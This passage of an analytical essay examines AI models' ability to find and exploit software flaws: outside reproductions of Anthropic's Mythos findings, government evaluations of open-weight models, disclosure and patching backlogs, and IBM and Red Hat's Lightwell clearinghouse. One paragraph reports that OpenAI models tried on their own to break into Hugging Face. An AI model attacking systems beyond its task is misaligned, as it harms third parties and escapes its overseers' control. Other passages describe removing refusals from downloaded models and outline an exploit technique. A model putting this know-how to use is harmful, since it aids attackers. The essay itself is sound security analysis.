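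Another security company, Vidoc Security, used stronger models that were publicly available. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed files containing flaws Mythos had found. The model first divided each file into sections, and a separate agent examined each one. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts, as well as a flaw in the encryption library Botan that let a forged certificate pass as trusted. Only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw, also in all three attempts. Neither fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg or in wolfSSL, another encryption library. In the best wolfSSL run, the model identified a missing check in the right place but was wrong about what an attacker could do with it.

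Vidoc Security had a large advantage because it knew which files to choose, but Anthropic had also assigned a single file to each copy of Mythos Preview. The main difference is that Anthropic had to pay for scanning all the files in which the model found nothing. Scanning one file cost Vidoc Security less than $30, so a thousand files would cost less than $30,000, not far from the nearly $20,000 that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD. This rough comparison leaves out the work of sorting real flaws from false alarms, but it suggests that a well-funded team could have run a similar search with a model that was already on sale.

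New flaws are better evidence than old ones, since nobody can tell the model where they are. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a workflow for finding vulnerabilities that a researcher built and used with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. The workflow reproduced findings like Anthropic's and also discovered zero-days in widely used software. The researcher credits the workflow, which organises the models' work, more than any particular model.

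These results fit Krishna's account of finding flaws. In each case, specialists did much of what Mythos had done with other models, but they had to build or set up a system first. Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt and a fairly simple set-up. But people of average skill didn't use the models in any of the experiments, so the results are more direct evidence for Krishna's view that experts didn't need Mythos than for his view that other people did.

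### What software maintainers found

The curl project, which maintains a library that programs use to transfer data, was a hard test for Mythos Preview. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. According to Epoch AI, Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Since the flaws those tools could find had already been removed, Mythos seems to have had little to add. The result is weaker evidence about a library like the bank's, which two volunteers maintain and perhaps nobody has ever scanned.

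Glasswing partners were more enthusiastic. Epoch AI cites Mozilla's view that Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new classes of flaw. Amazon Web Services considered it better than earlier models. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models, OpenAI's as well as Mythos, had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into its systems) in less than three weeks.

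Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare also noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, which helped them decide which minor bugs to fix. A company that only counted the flaws each model found could miss this difference.

### The larger gap in exploits

Anthropic's own June test of published patches shows the same division. Mythos Preview was slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing the flaws and much better at exploiting them. The test doesn't measure the ability to find unknown flaws, because a patch shows where to look. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless accept part of the sceptics' case. They write that models could probably have produced such exploits for a while, given enough time and a good enough set-up, and that Mythos changed how many could be produced and how quickly.

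The outside reproductions hardly tested this ability. Vidoc Security did not attempt the FreeBSD exploit, and Fort asked the models about it but did not run their answers. The exploit needs more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw gives the attacker room for only about 304. Mythos Preview got around this limit by spreading the instructions over 15 separate requests. None of the models in Fort's test suggested this, though several suggested other methods that looked plausible. Fort sees this creative step as Mythos's real advantage, but expects the gap to narrow if the other models get proper tools.

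The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has since run its own comparison of the models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which gives a model credit for each stage of an exploit it completes, and on CTF-Archive, a set of difficult puzzles in which the model has to break into a small program or system. CAISI ran the American models without the outer safeguards that ordinary customers encounter.

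| Model | Who could use it in July 2026 | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, with safeguards | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, by download | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview had a clear lead in writing exploits. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the puzzles, though the difference is within the margin of error. So Krishna's "good news" holds up reasonably well for finding flaws but poorly for exploiting them. He was asked about Mythos in general, but he spoke about what it had found.

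### Models that anyone can download

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model cost about half as much to run as its American rivals and that users could remove its safety controls.

Some observers quickly compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos. SecureWorld's *Alert* said in its headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but cautioned that nobody had independently confirmed some of Z.ai's broader claims, partly because outside researchers had only intermittent access to Mythos. The page for IBM's *GLM-5.2*, a podcast episode that also covered Lightwell's commercial launch, repeated the comparison but qualified it with "according to some". The tests behind such claims often measure the tools used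 with a model as well as the model itself. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that the security company Semgrep got its higher scores with a purpose-built workflow. In a test by another company, Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own tool.

Government testers put GLM-5.2 well below Mythos Preview. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on simulated networks. That put it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. A long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Opus model. It cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, but that model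 didn't get as far.

GLM-5.2 had the most trouble with long attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it often completed the reconnaissance or an early break-in but never finished any of the multi-stage challenges in one suite. Mythos Preview finishes about 29% of them, according to Anthropic figures collected by Epoch AI. An attacker using GLM-5.2 would therefore still have to take over when the model got stuck, and would need more skill than one using Mythos.

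The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, went further. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to let people download it by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI evaluated it jointly in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never gained full control in any of the 41 tasks. The leading American models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's judgement that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has access to the network. AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in the spring. Moonshot has since released the weights, so anyone could download an ability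 that helped alarm governments and companies in April within about four months, though Kimi K3 did not match the leading American models at writing exploits.

If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against that prediction, because the models it tested had only caught up with systems from before the jump in April. The closest candidate among the Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, appeared in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 reproduced 84.5% of the known flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, more than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Z.ai tested on ExploitBench, only those two scored higher. Z.ai ran these tests itself, and Epoch AI considers CyberGym scores too close to the maximum to separate the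 best models. Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

### Safeguards on the models now available

Anthropic soon extended this level of ability beyond Glasswing. It released Mythos 5, a modestly better successor, on 9 June. Since October, it has offered vetted security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. At these levels, its classifiers, the separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, are less strict than they are for other customers. With their safeguards off, OpenAI's newest models have also outperformed Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

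The most capable models are therefore the most likely to refuse a beginner who wants to attack a bank. Open-weight models refuse much less often. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks that did not mention a crime. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A user can also modify a downloaded model to remove its refusals, and no company can monitor the user or withdraw the copy. Modifying a model takes some skill, as does running a very large one on rented computers, but the modification is unnecessary if the model doesn't refuse in the first place.

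A government could meet those practical demands more easily than a lone beginner. Krishna's estimate about states is therefore more plausible than the broader idea that anybody can now attack a company, at least while the models best at writing exploits remain behind safeguards.

### Evidence from real attacks

Defenders used to have weeks to install a patch. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

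In a May 2026 article from IBM, Mark Hughes, who leads the company's cybersecurity services, said that exploiting a published vulnerability had taken 23 days on average a year earlier and now took nine hours "using some of these frontier models". He didn't give a source. The first figure sounds like an average from real attacks and the second like the time a capable model needs, in which case the two are not comparable. Nine hours is plausible as a measure of what models can do, since Mythos Preview wrote its first working Firefox exploit in just under an hour. It would need much better support as a measure of what criminals were doing that spring, especially because IBM sells protection against them.

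The same article cites IBM's 2026 Threat Intelligence Index, which recorded a 44% one-year rise in attacks that exploited applications open to the internet. It reports that AI was helping attackers find the flaws. These were real attacks, and because IBM was already quoting the figure in May, most of the rise must have come before Mythos. The figure therefore supports the view in IBM's press release that Lightwell was a response to a trend. But it doesn't show how much of the rise was due to AI, or whether there were more attackers. Existing groups working faster would produce the same rise as new groups that could not have attacked before, and Krishna's estimate is about new groups.

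Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its public release had not led to a catastrophe by June. But some of those comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos, and GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards. The absence of a catastrophe in the few weeks after its release is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if many people had an unrestricted model as good as Mythos.

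By July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI models had tried on their own to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The incident shows that such attacks can happen outside the laboratory, and that defenders benefit from freely available models too. We can't infer from it whether more states have acquired the ability. That would be difficult to establish even with good records of attacks, because a government that has learned to write its own exploits has good reason to hide it.

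## More flaws found than fixed

The flaws that defenders find with AI models stay dangerous until someone fixes them, and people still do most of the fixing. Suppose the two volunteers behind the bank's unpacking library can handle two security reports a month. They can keep up if outsiders send two a month, but if better tools raise that to ten, the backlog grows by eight a month and reaches 48 known but unfixed flaws after half a year.

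The danger to the bank is that other people with similar tools can find those flaws while the reports wait. If only the finder had such tools and the list stayed secret, the bank would hardly be worse off, because the flaws were in the library before anyone reported them. More fixes also mean more updates for the bank to install, each with its own patch gap. Trivial reports take time away from serious ones.

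In its update of 22 May, Anthropic called this an "interim period" of rapid discovery and slow patching that brings new risks. It expects the same models to make software much safer eventually, because developers will use them to catch mistakes before release. Stopping the search would not remove the risk in the meantime, since the flaws would remain in the code for others to find.

### From a candidate to an installed patch

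Anthropic (2026) tracks what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software on a public dashboard. The count starts with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model has produced, before any triage.

A candidate becomes a confirmed flaw when one of six outside security firms triages it and decides it is real. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step.

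The firm then discloses the flaw to the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some reports without the outside check, often because maintainers have asked to see everything, so not every disclosed flaw has been confirmed.

The maintainers then repeat much of the triage, because they know better than an outsider whether an attacker could reach the code. At curl, the data-transfer project that Mythos scanned in the spring, seven experienced maintainers do this work. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several people. They agree on a severity and work out a first patch only after this assessment. They were receiving three or four reports a week at the time.

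Finally, the bank and everyone else who runs the software have to install the patch. Anthropic doesn't count installations, and it warns that a released patch may not have reached many users.

The table compares the dashboard on 22 May, six days before IBM's announcement, with its latest update. The May figures for disclosures and patches come from Coopersmith's message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the number of confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026). All the figures cover every level of severity.

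| Stage | Who does the work | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | Outside security firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Disclosed | The firms, or Anthropic directly | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | The project's maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | Everyone who runs the software | Not counted | Not counted |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by then, several times as many as in May, but the models produced new ones faster than the firms reviewed them. As a result, the number that no firm had looked at grew from roughly 21,000 to 31,590.

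Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without outside review and 1,862 had come through the firms. The firms had not passed on about 4,100 other confirmed findings. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that it and the firms lack the capacity to report.

### Where "nearly 3,900" comes from

The figure in IBM's press release, nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, comes from Anthropic's May update. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities it found as high or critical.

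Reviewers, nearly all of them from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and of at least high severity. If the 62.4% rate holds for all 6,202, about 3,870 of them are real flaws of at least high severity.

Anthropic wrote that the model was "on track to have surfaced" nearly 3,900 such flaws even if it found nothing more, but IBM wrote that the model had "identified" them. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094. The other 2,780 or so were an estimate of how many they would confirm among 4,450 candidates they had not yet assessed.

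The estimate depends on the reviewed candidates being representative of the rest. If the reviewers had chosen those 1,752 at random, chance could shift the total by only a hundred or so. But Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings. If the reviewers began with the candidates rated critical, or those with the clearest proof, a smaller share of the rest might be confirmed. If that share were 40%, for example, the total would fall to about 2,900.

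The number of separate flaws could be lower still, because two different crashes can come from the same mistake in the code. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. By November it had marked 1,654 of the 7,349 entries as duplicates of its other findings. If the unreviewed candidates overlap to a similar extent, they contain considerably fewer separate flaws than their number suggests.

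Later reviews support one part of the assumption. As more candidates were reviewed, the share that proved real, counting all severities, rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November.

The severity ratings are harder to check. The dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of the outside firms for 1,868 findings, and 88% match exactly. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms downgraded only 57, or 4%, to medium or low. In May, reviewers had downgraded 31% of the real flaws that Claude rated high or critical. The models may have become better at rating severity, but the rate more likely fell because the comparison covers only findings in the ledger. The firms report serious flaws first, so many of the ones they have downgraded are probably not in it yet. The 88% therefore can't confirm the rate behind IBM's figure.

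IBM's argument for Lightwell survives the correction. Even the 1,094 flaws that people had confirmed were far more than maintainers had fixed.

### Repairs since May

By 22 May, Anthropic estimated it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 and published advisories for 65. Another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity were waiting for disclosure. Several maintainers had told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them more time to design patches.

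Anthropic's average of two weeks per patch seems inconsistent with these numbers, presumably because it covers only the flaws that maintainers had finished fixing. With 455 of the 530 still open, it leaves out the slowest cases, and the true average will be longer. The volunteers in the bank example, who released their fix after 14 days, were probably quicker than most.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most of the reports were still well within the 90 days that maintainers normally have. Anthropic had probably missed some patches, because maintainers don't always publish an advisory and it then has to search for the fix with Claude. Finally, Mythos Preview was adding work to an overloaded system even at a slow pace of disclosure, which Anthropic acknowledged was a "genuine problem."

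The November figures show that the early date of the first count was not the main reason it was low. By November, the 90-day period had long since ended for the 1,596 flaws, of all severities, that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches Anthropic knew about in November had been for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of them in over five months. The real share could be somewhat higher, because some of the 1,596 later proved to be duplicates and Anthropic may not know about every patch.

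Companies that repair their own code have moved faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. In three weeks, users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Opus 4.7, a model already on sale. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to who does the repairs, since open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers working through coordinated disclosure. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic doesn't say how serious the 2,100 were, but it fits the idea that open-source projects need paid developers more than they need bug reports.

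Anthropic responded by offering more reports to projects that opted in. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, announced OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project periodically and sends it the model's reports straight away, with no human review. By then Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed about 6,000, and it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity".

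This removes the delay before disclosure by handing the triage to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the company built the service for those that can keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The two volunteers with 48 flaws in their queue would not benefit from it.

### The dispute over fixes and severity

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is the most persistent outside critic of these figures. After the ledger's first weeks, Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through the candidates at its pace so far. Garrity accepted that many would be rejected in triage, but warned that attackers might find some of the real flaws before Anthropic got to them.

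VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) was much harsher. It reported on 9 November that maintainers had fixed 217 of 37,966 findings, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in the meantime. It called this "a staggering failure".

The German article *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked the figures against Anthropic's and found them accurate but partly misread. The 217 are the entries that the ledger marks as fixed. The dashboard has 629 patches because it includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. It had 421 in early September, so by that measure maintainers had added 208 in two months. Nobody had reported most of the 37,966, so maintainers could not have fixed them. A fairer rate is 629 of the 5,087 disclosed flaws,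 or 12%, which is still poor but up from 6% in May.

VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% true-positive rate, because Anthropic has withdrawn so many findings or marked them as duplicates. Much of the conflict comes from Anthropic's definition, which counts a finding as valid if the flaw is real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers don't intend to fix it. Cornelißen adds that the rate covers only the reviewed findings, about 17% of the total. The rate is good evidence that the models seldom invent flaws, but it doesn't measure how often they find new ones worth fixing.

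The disagreement over severity matters more for IBM's figure, because the count of 6,202 was originally based on the model's own ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Garrity complained that Anthropic doesn't publish the measurements behind its ratings, so outsiders can't explain the gap.

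According to Anthropic's dashboard, maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have, so one may rate a flaw critical and another low. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic also conceded in October that some maintainers consider its ratings inflated. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) covered VulnCheck's November findings in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

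Maintainers have rated only some of the flaws, typically those with a published advisory, and these may not be representative. But if the gap Garrity found applied to all the real flaws among the 6,202, roughly 3,150 would remain at high or critical severity, making IBM's figure nearly a quarter too high.

Careful checking before disclosure may also affect how many flaws maintainers fix. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, checking each one first and attaching a proof. Maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Cornelißen supplied these figures and has an interest in the comparison. A small search can also choose its targets and follow up on each report more easily than Anthropic can with 680 projects.

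### Forty-five reports to curl

The curl project has described in detail how much work such reports create for the people who receive them. Its maintainers spent a few hours checking the five findings from Mythos Preview's spring scan and rejected four. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that three of the four described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation and the fourth was an ordinary bug.

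curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November it received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, of which Claude rated one as medium and 44 as low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the maintainers' verdicts two weeks later. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the very weakness it warned about.

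Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability. Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The project had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which explains some of the rejections. Claude had rated none of the 45 as high or critical, so the result is weak evidence about the serious flaws counted in IBM's figure.

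Accurate reports can be a heavier burden than bad ones because maintainers can close a worthless report quickly, but somebody has to repair a real bug, even one no user has run into. Some of the patches that came with the 45 reports were almost right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix by hand. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. Stenberg suggested that curl might leave the programme if the findings stayed so trivial.

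In October, Stenberg (2026) argued in *ignore the slop* that projects serious about security cannot ignore reports written with AI. Such reports were typically correct by then, and a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it.

The pressure had already changed how the curl project works. The maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports in the summer and delayed a release by two weeks, after what Stenberg, in *Tag Archives*, called "huge pressure" over about four months. Since 26 October, curl has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Attackers can therefore read about such a flaw before a fix exists, but any volunteer can help assess and repair it. The maintainers evidently decided that the extra help mattered more than secrecy for these flaws.

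Anthropic did only a small part of this work. Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, counted 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026, six of them from Anthropic's two scans. Other people, many of them using other AI tools, sent most of the rest. At least for curl, the flood of reports that Lightwell is supposed to help with would have come without Mythos.

### Whether others find the same flaws first

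Slow repair is most dangerous if attackers find the same flaws in the meantime. Other defenders do find them. In September, Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, AISLE, the security company that had tested small models on Mythos's findings, discovered a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Stenberg thinks somebody else would probably have found the 45 problems in curl.

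VulnCheck treats the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as further evidence of such overlap. That seems to be a mistake, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that matches another of its own. It generally lists a finding that matches an already known issue as withdrawn. The withdrawn entries would be better evidence of overlap, but Anthropic also withdraws findings for other reasons.

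There is much less evidence that attackers are using these flaws. By 9 November, VulnCheck had linked 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of real attacks that used two of them. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a site's database. VulnCheck concludes that the evidence doesn't support the warnings about danger.

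The count is good evidence that Anthropic's published findings had not led to widespread attacks within seven months. It is weaker evidence about the thousands of flaws still unreported or unpatched, because most have no public record for VulnCheck to track. Attackers who found one would also have good reason to keep it secret.

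## How the threat became a case for a paid clearinghouse

The backlog shows that open-source projects need more people to repair flaws. It doesn't show that a company should sell the repairs, since governments or foundations could pay the maintainers directly and each bank could fix its own copies. IBM's case for Lightwell needs five claims, which its executives and Red Hat's have made in different places:

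- AI makes it cheaper to exploit flaws.
- Most of the software a large company runs is open source that no supplier supports.
- The models that find flaws can also help to fix them.
- One trusted intermediary can do the repairs better than companies working alone.
- Customers will pay for the service.

### Old software without a supplier

The tests of Mythos Preview support the claim about cheaper exploits, at least for people who can get such a model. But companies were already in trouble. RedMonk's *Securing Enterprise Open Source with Coalitions and Clearing Houses* (2026) is an interview with Gunnar Hellekson, the Red Hat vice president in charge of Lightwell, by an analyst firm that has Red Hat as a client. Hellekson and the interviewer agreed that Mythos had mostly revealed how bad things already were. Hellekson cited an estimate that the average time to exploit a flaw is now minus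 seven days, meaning attacks begin a week before a patch exists. By another estimate, the average company fails to patch half its critical vulnerabilities within a year.

If attacks really start that early, publishing patches faster would still be too late to stop many of them. Somebody would have to find and repair the flaws before attackers found them. That helps IBM's argument if Lightwell's members find the same flaws the attackers are looking for.

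Hellekson also estimated that 60 to 70% of a company's software is open source with no paid support, but warned that the figure was rough. Nobody has a contract to fix this software, but many volunteers still fix their own projects, and a company can get those fixes for free by installing the latest version.

Large companies often can't do that quickly. A new version usually changes more than the flaw, and any of the changes can break a program. Companies therefore pin many dependencies, keeping each program on the versions it was tested with. Julio Guijarro, a technology chief at Red Hat, said in The Stack's *Red Hat's $5 billion answer to Mythos* that some customers have the same library hundreds of times in different versions. IBM's product page, *Lightwell* (2026), gives an average of 581 vulnerabilities per audited codebase. Rudra (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Doesn't Wait for Upstream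 Maintainers to Act*, repeats a similar figure from Red Hat and describes these as known vulnerabilities, so many of them probably have a fix in a newer version. Companies can find such flaws without Mythos, but they need someone to move the fixes into the versions they run.

Mythos seems to have made customers worry more. Ashesh Badani, Red Hat's chief product officer, told The Stack that customers with access to the model began to wonder how exposed they were. Red Hat first offered to help with the software it already sold, but the customers wanted help with all the open-source software they had in production.

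### Using the same models for repair

Krishna told Masters of Scale that AI models were learning to write and understand code while also learning to exploit it. IBM therefore asked whether it could use them to fix "at least all open source", and quickly decided that it could. Krishna said that without the current AI tools, IBM could not have promised a well-made patch for whatever open source software a customer brought in, even with so many engineers.

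A repair is harder to check than a discovery. A proof of concept only has to crash the program, but a patch has to stop the crash, leave no other route to the same flaw and break nothing else. One of the fixes that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl would have created the weakness the scanner warned about. People make such mistakes too. Josh Bressers, who worked on security at Red Hat two decades ago and now hosts the podcast Open Source Security (2026), recalled that maintainers often rejected patches Bressers had thought correct and fixed the problem another way.

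Red Hat's answer is to combine the models with people. Máirín Duffy, a Red Hat engineer on the project, told Bressers that AI agents handle much of the routine triage and patching and pass the difficult cases to human specialists, whose corrections then improve the agents. This is more convincing for known flaws, where somebody has already worked out the fix and the agent only has to adapt it to older code, than for new ones. *IBM and Red Hat’s Project Lightwell*, from theCUBE Research, calls for evidence of how IBM detects false alarms and bad patches. IBM's latest results, from October, don't include the share of patches that failed or needed rework.

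### An intermediary that charges

According to Hellekson, a bank that finds a flaw in unsupported software has two bad options. It can write its own fix, but its developers then have to maintain a fork, a private version of the library, for as long as the application is in use. Or it can report the flaw upstream and hope that the maintainers fix it and keep it secret until they do.

An intermediary can spread the cost. If eleven banks use the unpacking library, one repair can replace eleven, and ten of the banks needn't pay for an AI model to search the same code. The saving is smaller if each bank has pinned a different version, since each version may need its own patch. The banks would also depend on IBM's queue and judgement. theCUBE Research asked what response times IBM would guarantee for critical flaws, and who would be liable if an approved patch made a system unstable.

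Krishna said Lightwell is good for society but "not altruistic", and that IBM means to charge "a fair price, not a usurious price". But IBM also promises to give the fixes to the original projects, where anyone can get them for free. Customers who can wait for the free fixes have less reason to pay, so IBM would seem to gain by making them wait longer.

The need to patch old versions partly removes this conflict. The two volunteers will fix version 4 of their library but probably not version 2, so a bank that has pinned version 2 still needs Red Hat's patch after the flaw is public. IBM could publish everything at once and still have something to sell. Customers already pay for similar work. FOSS Force's *Lightwell* (2026) compares the service to one from TuxCare, which has for years patched software its makers no longer support.

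### One report from the bank to the volunteers

Suppose the bank, which has pinned version 2 of the library, runs an AI model on its dependencies and itself finds on day 0 that the size check is missing. By day 3 its staff have confirmed that a customer's file could trigger the flaw, and they submit the flaw to the Clearinghouse.

The report omits the bank's name so that readers can't learn which bank has an unpatched flaw and where. Krishna compared this to telling people that a friend has found their wallet, without saying which friend. The anonymity protects the bank mainly from other members, because IBM and Red Hat presumably have to know which customer needs a fix for which version.

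*Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) describes how Red Hat then repeats the triage, checks whether the flaw affects the bank's version, and writes a patch for exactly that version. The code around the missing check may have changed between versions 2 and 4, so a fix for one won't necessarily fit the other. Rewriting a newer fix to suit older code is called backporting, and it is most of what Lightwell sells.

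Red Hat builds the corrected library on its own computers and adds a digital signature, which lets the bank check that nobody has altered the file since. The bank's developers fetch it from a Red Hat repository with the tools they already use for public packages. In a post for Red Hat, Hellekson mentions 24 hours as a possible time for a certified fix, so the bank might have one on day 4.

The flaw is still under embargo at this point, but other Clearinghouse members can get the same fix. Later it goes to a wider network of customers and, if the project still has a maintainer, upstream. Poireault writes that Red Hat coordinates with upstream before it builds the package, while Hellekson writes that members install the fix within hours and Red Hat contributes it upstream afterwards. Both accounts can be true if Red Hat consults the project's volunteers privately and they hold back their public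 release.

In an interview with Millward (2026), *Red Hat CEO Matt Hicks*, Red Hat's chief executive defended sharing patches privately first. Hicks said developers used to discuss flaws openly because exploits were so hard to write. Now that AI can write them, he said, Red Hat has to share patches within "smaller trusted circles" by default, as it used to do only for the worst flaws. Willison describes a case that supports Hicks. A maintainer of software for the programming language OCaml shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes somebody's automated tools were probing a website for the flaw.

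### Lightwell Network and Lightwell Clearinghouse

On 8 July, IBM launched Lightwell in two forms, both sold by annual subscription (IBM, 2026). One is Lightwell Network, a catalogue of packages that Red Hat has already repaired. Any organisation can subscribe. Members choose from the packages in the catalogue and receive the signed programs, their source code and a list of the components in each.

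Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier includes the Network and lets members report flaws, request fixes for particular versions and hear of problems before the public does. Badani described the two levels to The Stack as read-only access and a premium option for customers who want a say in which packages Lightwell covers. Only financial companies could join the Clearinghouse until 6 October, when IBM opened it to businesses in general (IBM, 2026).

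The early adopters IBM named in May were the card networks Visa and Mastercard and nine banks, including JPMorganChase, BNY, Citi and Wells Fargo. Duffy said in July that the companies helping to design Lightwell were also bringing in flaws they had found themselves, and that there was "no shortage" of findings to work on. Red Hat wasn't searching for flaws in libraries outside its own products, Duffy said.

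Such companies have old systems, strict regulators and money, which makes them unusually good customers for backports. Lightwell began with Java because that is where IBM sees the greatest need among regulated industries for fixes to pinned versions. IBM's launch announcement also mentioned Python, but in October Rudra still listed it as planned, along with JavaScript and .NET.

### Protection for members before the public

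Red Hat says embargoes in general protect customers, because publishing a severe flaw before a patch exists leaves every user defenceless. Under a traditional embargo, all users get the fix at the same time, but the Clearinghouse lets some users install it while the rest don't know they need it.

How much this matters depends on the length of the wait. Badani told The Stack that Red Hat was still balancing the time customers need against the risk of exploits and the demands of regulators. Red Hat's general policy is to prefer embargoes of less than 45 days, though it respects the wishes of whoever found the flaw. If the Clearinghouse used the full 45 days, and the bank took the same 63 days to install a patch as in the earlier example, the dates would look like this:

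| Event | Report goes straight to the volunteers | Report goes to the Clearinghouse |
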